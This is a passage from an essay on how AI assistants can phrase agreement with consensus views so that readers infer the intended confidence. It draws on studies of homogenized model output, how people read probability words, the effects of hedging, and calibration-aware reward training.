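If the firms use their own rankings, the first firm hires her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm makes its own ranking of the remaining two candidates and picks her 62.5% of the time, so one of the firms hires her 81.25% of the time overall. Even so, neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm, because if its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 40% chance of hiring her by using it too and a 37.5% chance with its own ranking.

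Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers a wide class of rankings. It applies if a second, independent ranking is worth having when it disagrees with the first about who is best, and if a firm does better when the rival that chose before it was less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the firms' own rankings are, there is a better algorithm that both firms will adopt even though doing so leaves them worse off in total.

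This result matters less for opinions than for hiring. Only one firm can hire a given candidate, but a tenant loses nothing when another tenant reaches the same truth first. Even in hiring, the loss from monoculture may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

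The result applies better to the search for new knowledge. Ten research groups that ask the same assistant which approach looks most promising may all try the same one, when it would be better for some to try the second or third. Mathematicians did this without AI when they put most of their effort into proving the unit distance conjecture and hardly tried to refute it.

### When models learn from opinions they have shaped

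People repeat what assistants tell them, and developers train new models on what people write. Some researchers fear that this loop could lead to knowledge collapse, in which the range of ideas people can easily find keeps shrinking.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the loop mathematically. Each person starts with one rough estimate of the same quantity. At each step, people average the opinions of those they listen to with an AI's output, and the AI moves its output towards a weighted average of people's current opinions. The best result the group could reach is the plain average of all the starting estimates. No new evidence arrives, so the AI can only change whose starting estimates count most.

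If the AI updates slowly enough, a developer can choose weights that bring the group closer to that average across a wide range of social networks. If it updates too fast, it mostly learns opinions it has already influenced, and no choice of weights reliably helps. Using separate AIs for separate topics helps at any update speed. In reality, new evidence keeps arriving, which should make the loop less harmful than in the model.

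Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, ran a similar loop on real but very small language models. They divided the same amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models, then retrained the models on their pooled output for ten rounds. The single model predicted human text best for the first few rounds, but the group of four did best over all ten. The group of sixteen started badly because each model had so little text, but it improved as the rounds went on.

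### Alike in output, in writing and in belief

Even if a model gives everyone similar answers, their writing may still differ, and people who write alike may hold different beliefs. Most of the evidence is about the models' output.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar pairs of answers were, on a scale where unrelated texts score 0.1 to 0.2. For 79% of the requests, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

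Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same request will always resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests. They measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7 for similarity, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but much of it came from using answers to unrelated requests as the comparison. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would have been.

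In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided similarity scores by asking for a single word. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. When he asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them. In models with released intermediate versions, the largest shift towards the common answers came during training on example replies.

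Any tree is a correct answer, so the census provides little evidence about consensus views. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant because it counts factual claims. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. They measured variety as the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the real mixture. Two claims that each appear half the time count as 2, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as about 1.4.

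Every model produced a narrower range of claims than the top 40 pages of a Google search. Larger models had a narrower range than smaller ones, and giving a model search results widened its range. The range widened over three years in most model families, which is the opposite of what we would expect from knowledge collapse.

More variety on this measure isn't always better. If the evidence favours the economists' view of rent control by nine to one, a model that presented each side half the time would score higher than one that presented them in proportion to the evidence. And some of the extra claims on web pages are false.

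Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had 247 people write short essays with no AI, with one assistant (ChatGPT or Claude), or with both. The similarity of the ideas in different people's essays averaged 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The rise with one assistant was statistically significant but small, and the difference between one assistant and two could have been chance (p = 0.065). The two assistants were also given different roles, such as raising counterarguments in the argumentative essays, and these roles may have mattered more than the second model.

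Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) point out in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* that shared writing conventions make texts clearer and easier to assess. Their mathematical model is about style, and they say it doesn't cover content or perspective.

There is very little evidence on beliefs. Hewitt and colleagues measured how far apart people's policy opinions were before and after one conversation with an AI. The spread grew slightly, by about 0.1 points on the 0–10 scale, although the difference from people who had only discussed travel was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the deliberative polls they used for comparison, the spread fell by 0.13.

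That is mild evidence against rapid homogenization, but the conversations lasted only ten minutes on average. A cascade requires people to hear each other's conclusions, and knowledge collapse requires several generations of models. None of these studies tracked a population's beliefs over months or years of using assistants, so nobody knows whether assistants are making opinions more alike.

### Why muted wording would help so little

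Suppose three tenants are 40%, 60% and 80% sure that rent control doesn't improve supply. They ask the same assistant, and each moves halfway towards the confidence she reads into its answer. If they take a firm answer to mean 95%, they end up at 67.5%, 77.5% and 87.5%. If they take a muted answer to mean 70%, they end up at 55%, 65% and 75%. The gap between the most and least confident tenant falls from 40 points to 20 in both cases, so the muted answer leaves their opinions less confident but just as alike.

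Their votes may not differ either. The first tenant started on the other side, but after the muted answer all three lean the same way.

A muted answer preserves variety of opinion only if people give it less weight. Wu and colleagues found that hedged replies moved people less, which suggests that people might do so. If the three tenants moved only a third of the way towards 70%, they would end up at 50%, 63% and 77%, leaving a gap of 27 points. But muted answers would also preserve variety of opinion about human-caused warming, where the remaining differences would mostly be mistakes.

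The better argument for muted wording is that it makes a shared error easier to correct. Suppose a good new study favours the opposite view by three to one. Someone who was 70% sure should drop to 44% and change sides, while someone who was 99% sure should drop only to 97%. Being easy to sway helps when the evidence justifies 70% confidence, as it might for some findings of medium confidence, but graded endorsement has the same benefit there. When the evidence justifies 99%, muted wording could let one misleading study turn millions of people against a true claim.

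### Dissenting arguments and different models

An assistant can preserve disagreement better by naming the best argument against the view it endorses. If a tenant asks whether rent control works, it might say, "Probably not, since most studies found that the supply of rental homes fell. The best counterargument is that controlled flats are cheaper, so a city could have fewer rental homes and still have more that people can afford." Unlike a muted tone, this gives the tenant an argument to check, and different tenants may reach different conclusions. It also keeps the argument in circulation, so people can still find it if the majority turns out to be wrong.

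This works only where there is a decent opposing argument to name. An assistant that volunteered an argument against vaccines to every parent would spread doubts that the evidence doesn't support.

Every user might also hear the same objection. Parikh found that when models avoided the most common answer, they usually agreed on the second. For example, 91% of the condiments that weren't ketchup were mustard. If assistants treat dissent the same way, one objection to rent control research will become well known and the others will rarely come up. A developer could have the assistant choose among several good objections, or pick the one that best fits the user's situation. Instructions may help a little. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for originality cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but didn't reliably increase the number of different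 ideas.

Comparing different models could expose errors that no single assistant would catch. If two assistants are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, comparing them will expose nine out of ten of the first one's errors. The comparison will expose only three out of ten if the second repeats 70% of the first one's mistakes.

Today's models may be closer to the second case. In Parikh's census, 27 of the 105 models never gave an answer that was theirs alone. Hewitt and colleagues' six models also had similar effects on people's opinions, but this is weak evidence because there were only about 40 people per model and topic. A tenant who asks ChatGPT and then Claude may not be getting two independent opinions. More of Kumar and colleagues' writers also felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one.

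In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, personalised assistants can preserve differences in writing style. But an assistant that adapted its answers to each user's existing opinions would keep people's factual beliefs different by telling them what they already thought.

A developer has some influence over the variety of evidence its own assistant uses, though it can't supply a whole market of different models. It can let the assistant search for sources, which widened the range of claims in Wright and colleagues' tests. It can also try to keep firsthand reports in the training data and exclude text that merely repeats the assistant's earlier answers.

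## Choosing words that readers take as intended

An assistant's wording should give the user the same credence the assistant holds. An answer's expressed credence is the credence that a competent reader would infer from its wording. Suppose a tenant asks whether rent control improves the supply of rental homes, and the assistant, which is 90% sure that it doesn't, answers, "Probably not." A competent reader might infer a credence of only 75%, which is 15 points lower than the assistant's own.

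In *Perception of Probability Words*, a 2019 University of Illinois survey of 123 people, the median reading of "probably not" was a 25% chance, and half of the people put it between 15% and 30%. "Probably not" is therefore too weak for a denial that deserves 90% confidence, while a flat "no" is too strong.

### How likely people think "likely" is

Kucharski (2026), in *CAPphrase*, asked more than 5,000 people in an online quiz to give each of 19 phrases a probability from 0 to 100%. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, measured how much their answers differed.

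| Phrase | Middle answer | Range without the lowest and highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Very good chance | 80% | 70–90% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Little chance | 10% | 5–20% |

Most quiz-takers were native English speakers, and many were highly educated, so the general public may differ even more. Expertise doesn't seem to help. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, found that statisticians disagreed about such phrases much as other people did. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when the subject was an avalanche. One took it to mean 8 slopes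 in 100. A 10% chance of setting off an avalanche may seem high to someone about to ski the slope, so the same word can stand for a lower number when the stakes are higher.

A developer can use the quiz data to choose between phrases. If an assistant's credence is *c*, and readers of a phrase give it an average of *m* with a standard deviation of *s*, the typical gap between the credence it means and the one readers infer is

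√((*m* − *c*)² + *s*²).

The first term is large when readers' average interpretation of a phrase is far from the intended probability, and the second is large when readers disagree about what the phrase means. For a 10% chance that rent control improves supply, the typical gap is 14 points with "unlikely" and 8 with "little chance". For an 80% credence in the drought finding, it is 13 points with "likely" and 10 with "a very good chance".

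The formula treats overconfidence and underconfidence as equally bad, which they may not be. For a credence of 90%, the typical gap is 7 points for "almost certain" and 12 for "highly likely". But about nine in ten people take "almost certain" to mean 90% or more, so nearly all users who misread it would end up too confident.

"I think" and "I believe" leave the strength of a claim especially unclear. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) concede that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence. In the sample sentences that a language model wrote for them, "I believe" appears under both moderate and low confidence. An assistant can say "I'd put it at about 90%" to show both that a judgement is its own and how confident it is.

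Language models mostly use probability words as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. Models and people ranked the expressions in the same order. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. Some people take the word to mean an even chance, and others almost none. An assistant that uses "possible" for a claim with about a 50% chance of being true will make it sound very unlikely to many readers.

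### Published scales

One remedy is to define probability words in advance. In 1964, Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed a scale on which "probable" meant 63% to 87%. When researchers later tested 23 NATO officers who knew the scale, their interpretations of the words didn't match it.

Current scales also differ from one another. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen (2022) reports that "likely" means 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% for NATO. He adds that organisations rarely test their scales on readers, and that such tests often find large gaps between the official meanings and readers' interpretations. Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that British officials define a "realistic possibility" as a 40–50% chance, but answers to his quiz ranged from 25% to 80%.

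According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, showing people the IPCC's table of probability terms made their interpretations only slightly more consistent with it. They also tended to read high probabilities as lower than the panel meant, and low ones as higher. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested a simpler method on 924 people by putting the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Readers' interpretations then matched the official scale 66% of the time, compared with 32% when they saw only the words.

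Few chatbot users will ever look up a scale, so the number in brackets is the part worth copying. OpenAI's 2025 default was to avoid percentages, but it allowed them when a user asked for a number. In other cases, an assistant can express the same probability in ordinary words, such as "about nine times in ten".

### What readers think the doubt is about

Readers may not know what a number measures, even when the number itself is clear. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. "I'm 80%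 sure that warming has increased drought in some regions" avoids most of this confusion because it attaches the number to a claim.

Small changes in wording also affect what readers think caused the AI's doubt. In an experiment with 404 people, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI's first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") with impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). When asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, people mentioned the AI's own limitations in 21% of answers about the first-person hedges and 7% of answers about the impersonal ones. They more often attributed the impersonal hedges to conflicting information or a hard question.

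When an assistant is unsure because the evidence is thin, as with drought, it should describe the evidence rather than its own uncertainty. "I'm not sure" would suggest to the farmer that a better assistant could settle the matter, when in fact she needs to wait for better soil records.

Some readers don't take a hedge as a sign of doubt. Teigen describes research on doctors who soften the news by saying a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often realise this, but those who take the words literally are misled about their health. A few people in Kim and colleagues' experiment likewise thought the AI hedged to avoid liability or to seem more human. Giving the reason for a doubt makes these readings less plausible. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found, in interviews with 12 people who read long AI answers, that readers also had trouble telling how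 much of a passage a doubt applied to.

### What hedges do to people's decisions

Kim and colleagues measured whether people ended up with the right answer. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and the AI was wrong on four. In the two hedging groups, the AI hedged half of its answers, whether or not they were right.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
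|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. They seem to have worked by making people warier of the AI in general, since people who saw them did about as well on its unhedged answers (73.6%) as on its hedged ones (75.7%). These people were also less willing to use the AI again. General wariness helps when an AI is wrong half the time, but an assistant that repeats well-supported consensus views is wrong much less often, so the same wariness would make its users reject far more correct answers.

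The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions in English and in their other language, along with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was wrong when it used strong wording on exam questions.

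| Language | People relied on strongly worded answers | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The last column estimates how often someone would rely on a wrong answer when the wording is strong. The estimate is rough because it combines trivia questions with exam questions and assumes that people trust right and wrong answers equally.

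GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, yet people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where hedging is a normal part of polite speech. An "I think" translated from English into Japanese may therefore express more confidence than the original. A developer who tuned the wording in English would have to test it again in every other language.

Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain answers, with no marker of confidence, even more than on ones such as "It's definitely...". So if someone asks whether human activity has warmed the climate, "Yes, it has" is firm enough. For the same reason, leaving out real uncertainty can lead people to rely on an answer too much.

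Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much it matters which answers an AI hedges. In their game, a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI picks one of 24 pieces without showing the person its choice. The researchers showed recorded moves to 210 people in Britain and asked whether they would accept each one. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. People who saw its original messages accepted 79% of the right moves and 78% of the wrong ones, so they could not tell them apart.

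Adding an exact description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57% and left acceptance of right moves at 79%. The AI sounded as confident as before, but people now had something to check. This is good evidence for giving the tenant study results as well as a probability.

For one group, the researchers then hedged some of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. No real assistant could hedge this way, because it would have to know which of its moves were wrong. For another group, the hedges followed the AI's measured uncertainty, and 13 of the 42 hedged moves were right. Acceptance of those right moves fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell only from 57% to 41%. Thirteen moves is a small sample, and the drop for wrong moves was not statistically significant.

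Uniform lukewarm agreement hedges every answer, whether right or wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions with the consensus view and 900 of its answers are right. If hedges had the same effects as in this last group, users would hesitate over about 340 more right answers and only 16 more wrong ones. The real harm could be much smaller, because judging factual claims differs from placing puzzle pieces, and some people who didn't accept a move only wanted the AI to check it. Still, hedging everything would do more harm than good unless the imbalance were about twenty times smaller or missed errors were far worse than needless doubt.

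Graded endorsement can avoid this only if an assistant hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Current models often fail to do this, according to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026).

### When a hedge sounds like a dispute among experts

A lukewarm answer about human-caused warming, such as "That seems to be right," can also mislead readers. People often hedge about disputed matters, so a reader may well infer that climate scientists disagree.

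Research on science communication suggests that it is harmful to imply by accident that experts disagree. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) separated uncertainty about measurements, such as error ranges, from reported disagreement among experts. Telling people about measurement uncertainty usually had either no effect or a positive effect on their trust or beliefs. Reports of disagreement usually had a negative effect.

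Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found much the same about numbers in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Across five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, they showed 5,780 people figures such as the unemployment rate. Giving a range around a figure made people see it as less certain but barely reduced their trust in it or its source. A vague verbal warning that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more, though still not by much.

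An assistant can therefore be open about what scientists don't know without sounding less sure of what they do know. The IPCC's best estimate is that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.07°C by the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. An assistant that answers "Yes, by about 1.1°C, give or take a quarter of a degree" correctly limits the uncertainty to the amount of warming, while "That seems to be right" implies doubt about whether the warming happened.

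Presenting both sides can mislead people even when they have the correct numbers. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told people how many members of an expert panel took each side of various issues. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts overall and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from those without one. If an assistant says "97% of climate scientists agree" and then gives each side a paragraph, users may remember the two paragraphs rather than the figure.

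In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to hearing that experts agree. Some of the 10,527 participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The message raised their estimates of the scientists' agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to put the average reader above about 68% of people who hadn't read it. It raised their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to put the average reader above 52% to 54% of those people. It did not directly raise support for public action. The effects were larger among people who had underestimated the consensus, including those on the political right and those with less trust in climate scientists.

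Stating the consensus clearly therefore corrects mistakes about what experts think but does little to override people's own judgement, so there is less reason to worry that plain agreement threatens their epistemic autonomy. A report of what experts think also can't replace the assistant's own answer, because someone can accept that the experts agree and barely change her mind.

Defenders of muted wording can reply that some consensus views turn out to be wrong, and that people who heard them as certainties will then trust the source less. Some evidence supports this. Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults an announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, worded with certainty or with uncertainty, and then gave them conflicting information. Trust and willingness to get vaccinated fell further among those who had read the certain version. Warren and colleagues' interviewees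 expected to react the same way to a chatbot. One said he would "probably not use AI again" if a high-confidence answer proved wrong.

People may be more forgiving than they predict. Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with various confidence labels and sources. The labels and sources slightly affected how people judged the chatbot at first, but these effects vanished once people learned whether the answer was right. However, a single wrong answer about gardening matters much less than a reversal on vaccines.

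The case for lukewarm agreement is sound for claims that deserve less than near-certainty, such as those about vaccine effectiveness early in a pandemic, but it doesn't justify lukewarm agreement with near-certain ones. Of a thousand claims that each deserve 99% confidence, about ten will turn out false. An assistant that agreed only lukewarmly with all thousand would reduce the harm from those ten, but it would give users needless doubts about the other 990.

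### Answers for the four claims

An answer about a consensus view should let the reader distinguish between what experts believe, how strong the evidence is, and what the assistant adds. The answers in the second column below do this. They are written for an assistant that has read the research but not analysed any data.

| Question | Better answer | Worse answer | What a reader would wrongly conclude |
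|---|---|---|---|
| Has human activity warmed the climate? | "Yes. Climate scientists agree on this almost unanimously. Thermometers, satellites and ocean buoys all show warming, and its pattern fits greenhouse gases but not a brighter sun. My answer rests on their measurements." | "Most scientists think so, and they may well be right." | Many climate scientists disagree, and the question is still open. |
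| Has human-caused warming increased drought? | "There's a very good chance that it has in some regions. The IPCC has medium confidence in this for agricultural and ecological drought. Long records of soil moisture are scarce, so the evidence is weaker than for warming itself. The IPCC gives no probability, but from its assessment I'd say about 80%." | "The IPCC says it's likely that climate change causes drought." | The IPCC puts the probability at 66% or more, and the finding applies everywhere. |
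| Does rent control improve the supply of affordable housing? | "There's little chance, about 10%, that it adds rental homes. Most economists surveyed think it doesn't improve supply, and only one of 16 studies in a recent review found a rise. I'd add that such studies usually count homes at any rent, so a city could have fewer rental homes but more cheap ones." | "I think the economists are right that rent control doesn't work." | The assistant has checked the economists' work, and rent control doesn't lower rents either. |
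| Is slavery wrong? | "Yes. Nobody should own, sell or beat another person, whatever they gain by it. Philosophers with very different theories agree, but you don't need their word or mine to see why." | "Most ethicists today consider slavery wrong." | Some ethicists defend slavery, and the assistant may have doubts too. |

Nobody has tested these answers on readers, and some of the wording choices could backfire. Petridis and colleagues cite research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers, whether or not the answers were right. The drought answer might therefore sound more certain than a shorter answer that uses the same phrase, "very good chance." Putting the strength of the claim in the first sentence reduces this risk somewhat, because a user who stops reading there will still have seen it.

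When a user wants only one sentence, the assistant can usually put its own contribution first. "There's little chance that it adds rental homes, judging by most studies" gives the conclusion, how confident the assistant is, and the evidence it relies on. The assistant should not shorten this to "Economists say no, and I agree", because that implies it has formed a separate opinion when it hasn't.

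The warming answer uses "My answer rests on their measurements" instead of "I haven't checked this myself". Both are true, but readers tend to attribute first-person hedges to the AI's own weaknesses, so the second could sound like doubt after a firm "yes". The risk is smaller for rent control because that answer already includes a 10% chance of being wrong.

The slavery answer gives its reason before it mentions any experts, and it doesn't include a probability. "I'm 99.9% sure that slavery is wrong" would express very high confidence, but it would also suggest that some future finding could lower that confidence.

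## Training a model to match its words to its confidence

The answers suggested for the four claims assume an assistant that is 90% sure about rent control and chooses words to match that confidence. Most models that researchers have tested do this badly. They tend to sound equally sure whether they would give the same answer every time they were asked or only half the time.

### How well hedges follow confidence now

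To measure the problem, researchers need to estimate a model's confidence independently of its wording, which they usually do by asking the same question many times. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) took a model's answer, sampled 20 more answers to the same question, and had a second model judge whether each one supported the original claim. A supporting answer counted as 1, a contradicting one as 0, and an answer that did neither as a half. Suppose 16 of the 20 additional answers to the tenant agree that rent control doesn't improve supply, 2 disagree and 2 don't address it. The scores add up to 17 out of 20, which puts the model's internal confidence at 85%. This is a working estimate, because the numbers change with the sampling settings.

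The second model also rated how decisive each answer sounded, from 0 to 1. Faithfulness is the match between this expressed confidence and the model's internal confidence. A flat "It doesn't" from a model with 85% internal confidence is 0.15 too decisive, so it scores 0.85. Liu and colleagues averaged the scores so that every level of internal confidence counted equally, which means a model that always sounded certain would get 0.5. Without instructions about uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62.

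A developer shouldn't rely on this score alone. By the same arithmetic, a model that sounded 70% sure of everything would get 0.71, higher than any of those averages, even though users would learn nothing from its wording. Liu and colleagues also checked whether models sounded more decisive when they were more confident. The correlation was 0.23 or lower for 14 of the 16 models, and negative for some.

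*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested whether models use hedges consistently in their own way, so that "perhaps" from one model reliably means 90%. It calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedge a model used, for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. The averages for different hedges were close together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread across hedges was about 8% of their mean, so if the mean were 80%, a typical hedge would be only about 6 points away from it. The meanings also shifted between subjects. The averages from one set of questions predicted GPT-5's confidence to within 11 points on further questions from that set, but only to within 26 points on other sets. Models did rank their hedges fairly consistently, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. When the researchers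 left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between subjects for one 32-billion-parameter model fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

Putting a known probability into words is an easier task, and at least one leading model does it well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on 100 probability estimates from an imaginary forecasting system. For each estimate, the models chose one of seven terms for the event's likelihood and one of seven for the forecast's certainty. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the words tracked the numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, where no model scored above 0.40. Telling the models the likelihood and the amount of evidence directly didn't help.

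The certainty scale measures something close to resilience, which depends on how much evidence lies behind a credence. The test may exaggerate the failure, though. For a likelihood of 45%, the estimates typically varied by 7 points in the least certain forecasts and under 2 in the most certain, and many people would describe both kinds of forecast with the same word. When the researchers judged certainty by the spread of the estimates instead of the amount of evidence behind them, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

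A model can also mislead when its words match its internal confidence. If it has memorized the economists' verdict, it will give the tenant the same answer 20 times out of 20, and resampling will put its internal confidence at 100%, although the evidence supports about 90%. Training for graded endorsement therefore has to match the model's confidence to the evidence as well as its words to its confidence.

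### Why ordinary training makes models sound sure

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how sure the guess sounds.

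In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they asked for its confidence, its calibration measures were exactly those of a model that claims to be 100% sure of every answer. The model learned this mirroring from a reward that didn't depend on confidence. If the answer key for a consensus view is the consensus itself, the same reward also gives a model no incentive to detect weak evidence.

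Training on human preferences also discourages models from expressing uncertainty. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones, with words such as "definitely", only 0.82. Human raters didn't favour emphatic answers either, but they were biased against hedged ones. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested preferred answers with high stated confidence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that models learn from such preferences to produce whatever looks like knowledge.

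These results are from older models, and developers have since changed their methods. A developer who reacts to such results by rewarding hedges will get a model that hedges too much, because it can earn the reward by hedging everything. To avoid this, the reward has to depend on whether the claim was true.

### A score that favours honest confidence

A proper scoring rule scores probability statements so that stating one's true credence gives the best expected score. One example is the Brier score, used earlier to test whether credences are consistent. For a single claim, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who says 90% therefore loses 0.1², or 0.01, if the claim is true and 0.9², or 0.81, if it is false.

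If the chance that the claim is true is *p* and the stated confidence is *c*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

The first term on the right depends only on the claim, so nothing the speaker says can reduce it. The second is zero when *c* equals *p* and grows with the distance between them, whether the speaker is overconfident or underconfident.

| Stated confidence | Expected loss if the claim is 90% likely | Expected loss if the claim is 60% likely |
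|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.180 | 0.240 |
| 65% | 0.153 | 0.243 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| 99% | 0.098 | 0.392 |

Mirroring, which assigns 99% to both claims, adds very little loss on the first and a great deal on the second. A uniformly lukewarm 65% does the reverse. If the two kinds of claim are equally common, mirroring loses 0.245 per claim on average, lukewarm agreement 0.198, and graded endorsement 0.165. Mirroring beats the uniform 65% only when more than about 73% of the claims are of the 90% kind. Graded endorsement beats both for any mix, provided the model can tell the two kinds of claim apart.

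Squaring the distance between confidence and outcome matters because the plain distance would reward overconfidence. For a claim that is 60% likely to be true, an honest "60%" would get an average penalty of 0.48 and "100%" only 0.40, so training would push the model to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

Near the top of the scale, the Brier score penalizes overconfidence only lightly. Stating 99% for a claim that has a 90% chance of being true adds just 0.008 to the loss on average, although it understates the risk of error tenfold. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes this more heavily. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the speaker gave to the actual outcome. A false claim stated at 99% has a loss of 4.6 and one stated at 90% has a loss of 2.3, whereas the Brier losses are 0.98 and 0.81. For an assistant that deals mostly in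 well-supported views, much of the difference between a good and a bad answer lies in this high-confidence range.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues added a Brier score penalty to the ordinary reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model reports *q* = *p*, where it equals *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

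They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, on 20,000 of the questions with missing paragraphs, and tested it on similar questions and six other sets, including trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, calculated after grouping answers by stated confidence.

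| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 37 points | 46 points |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 21 points |

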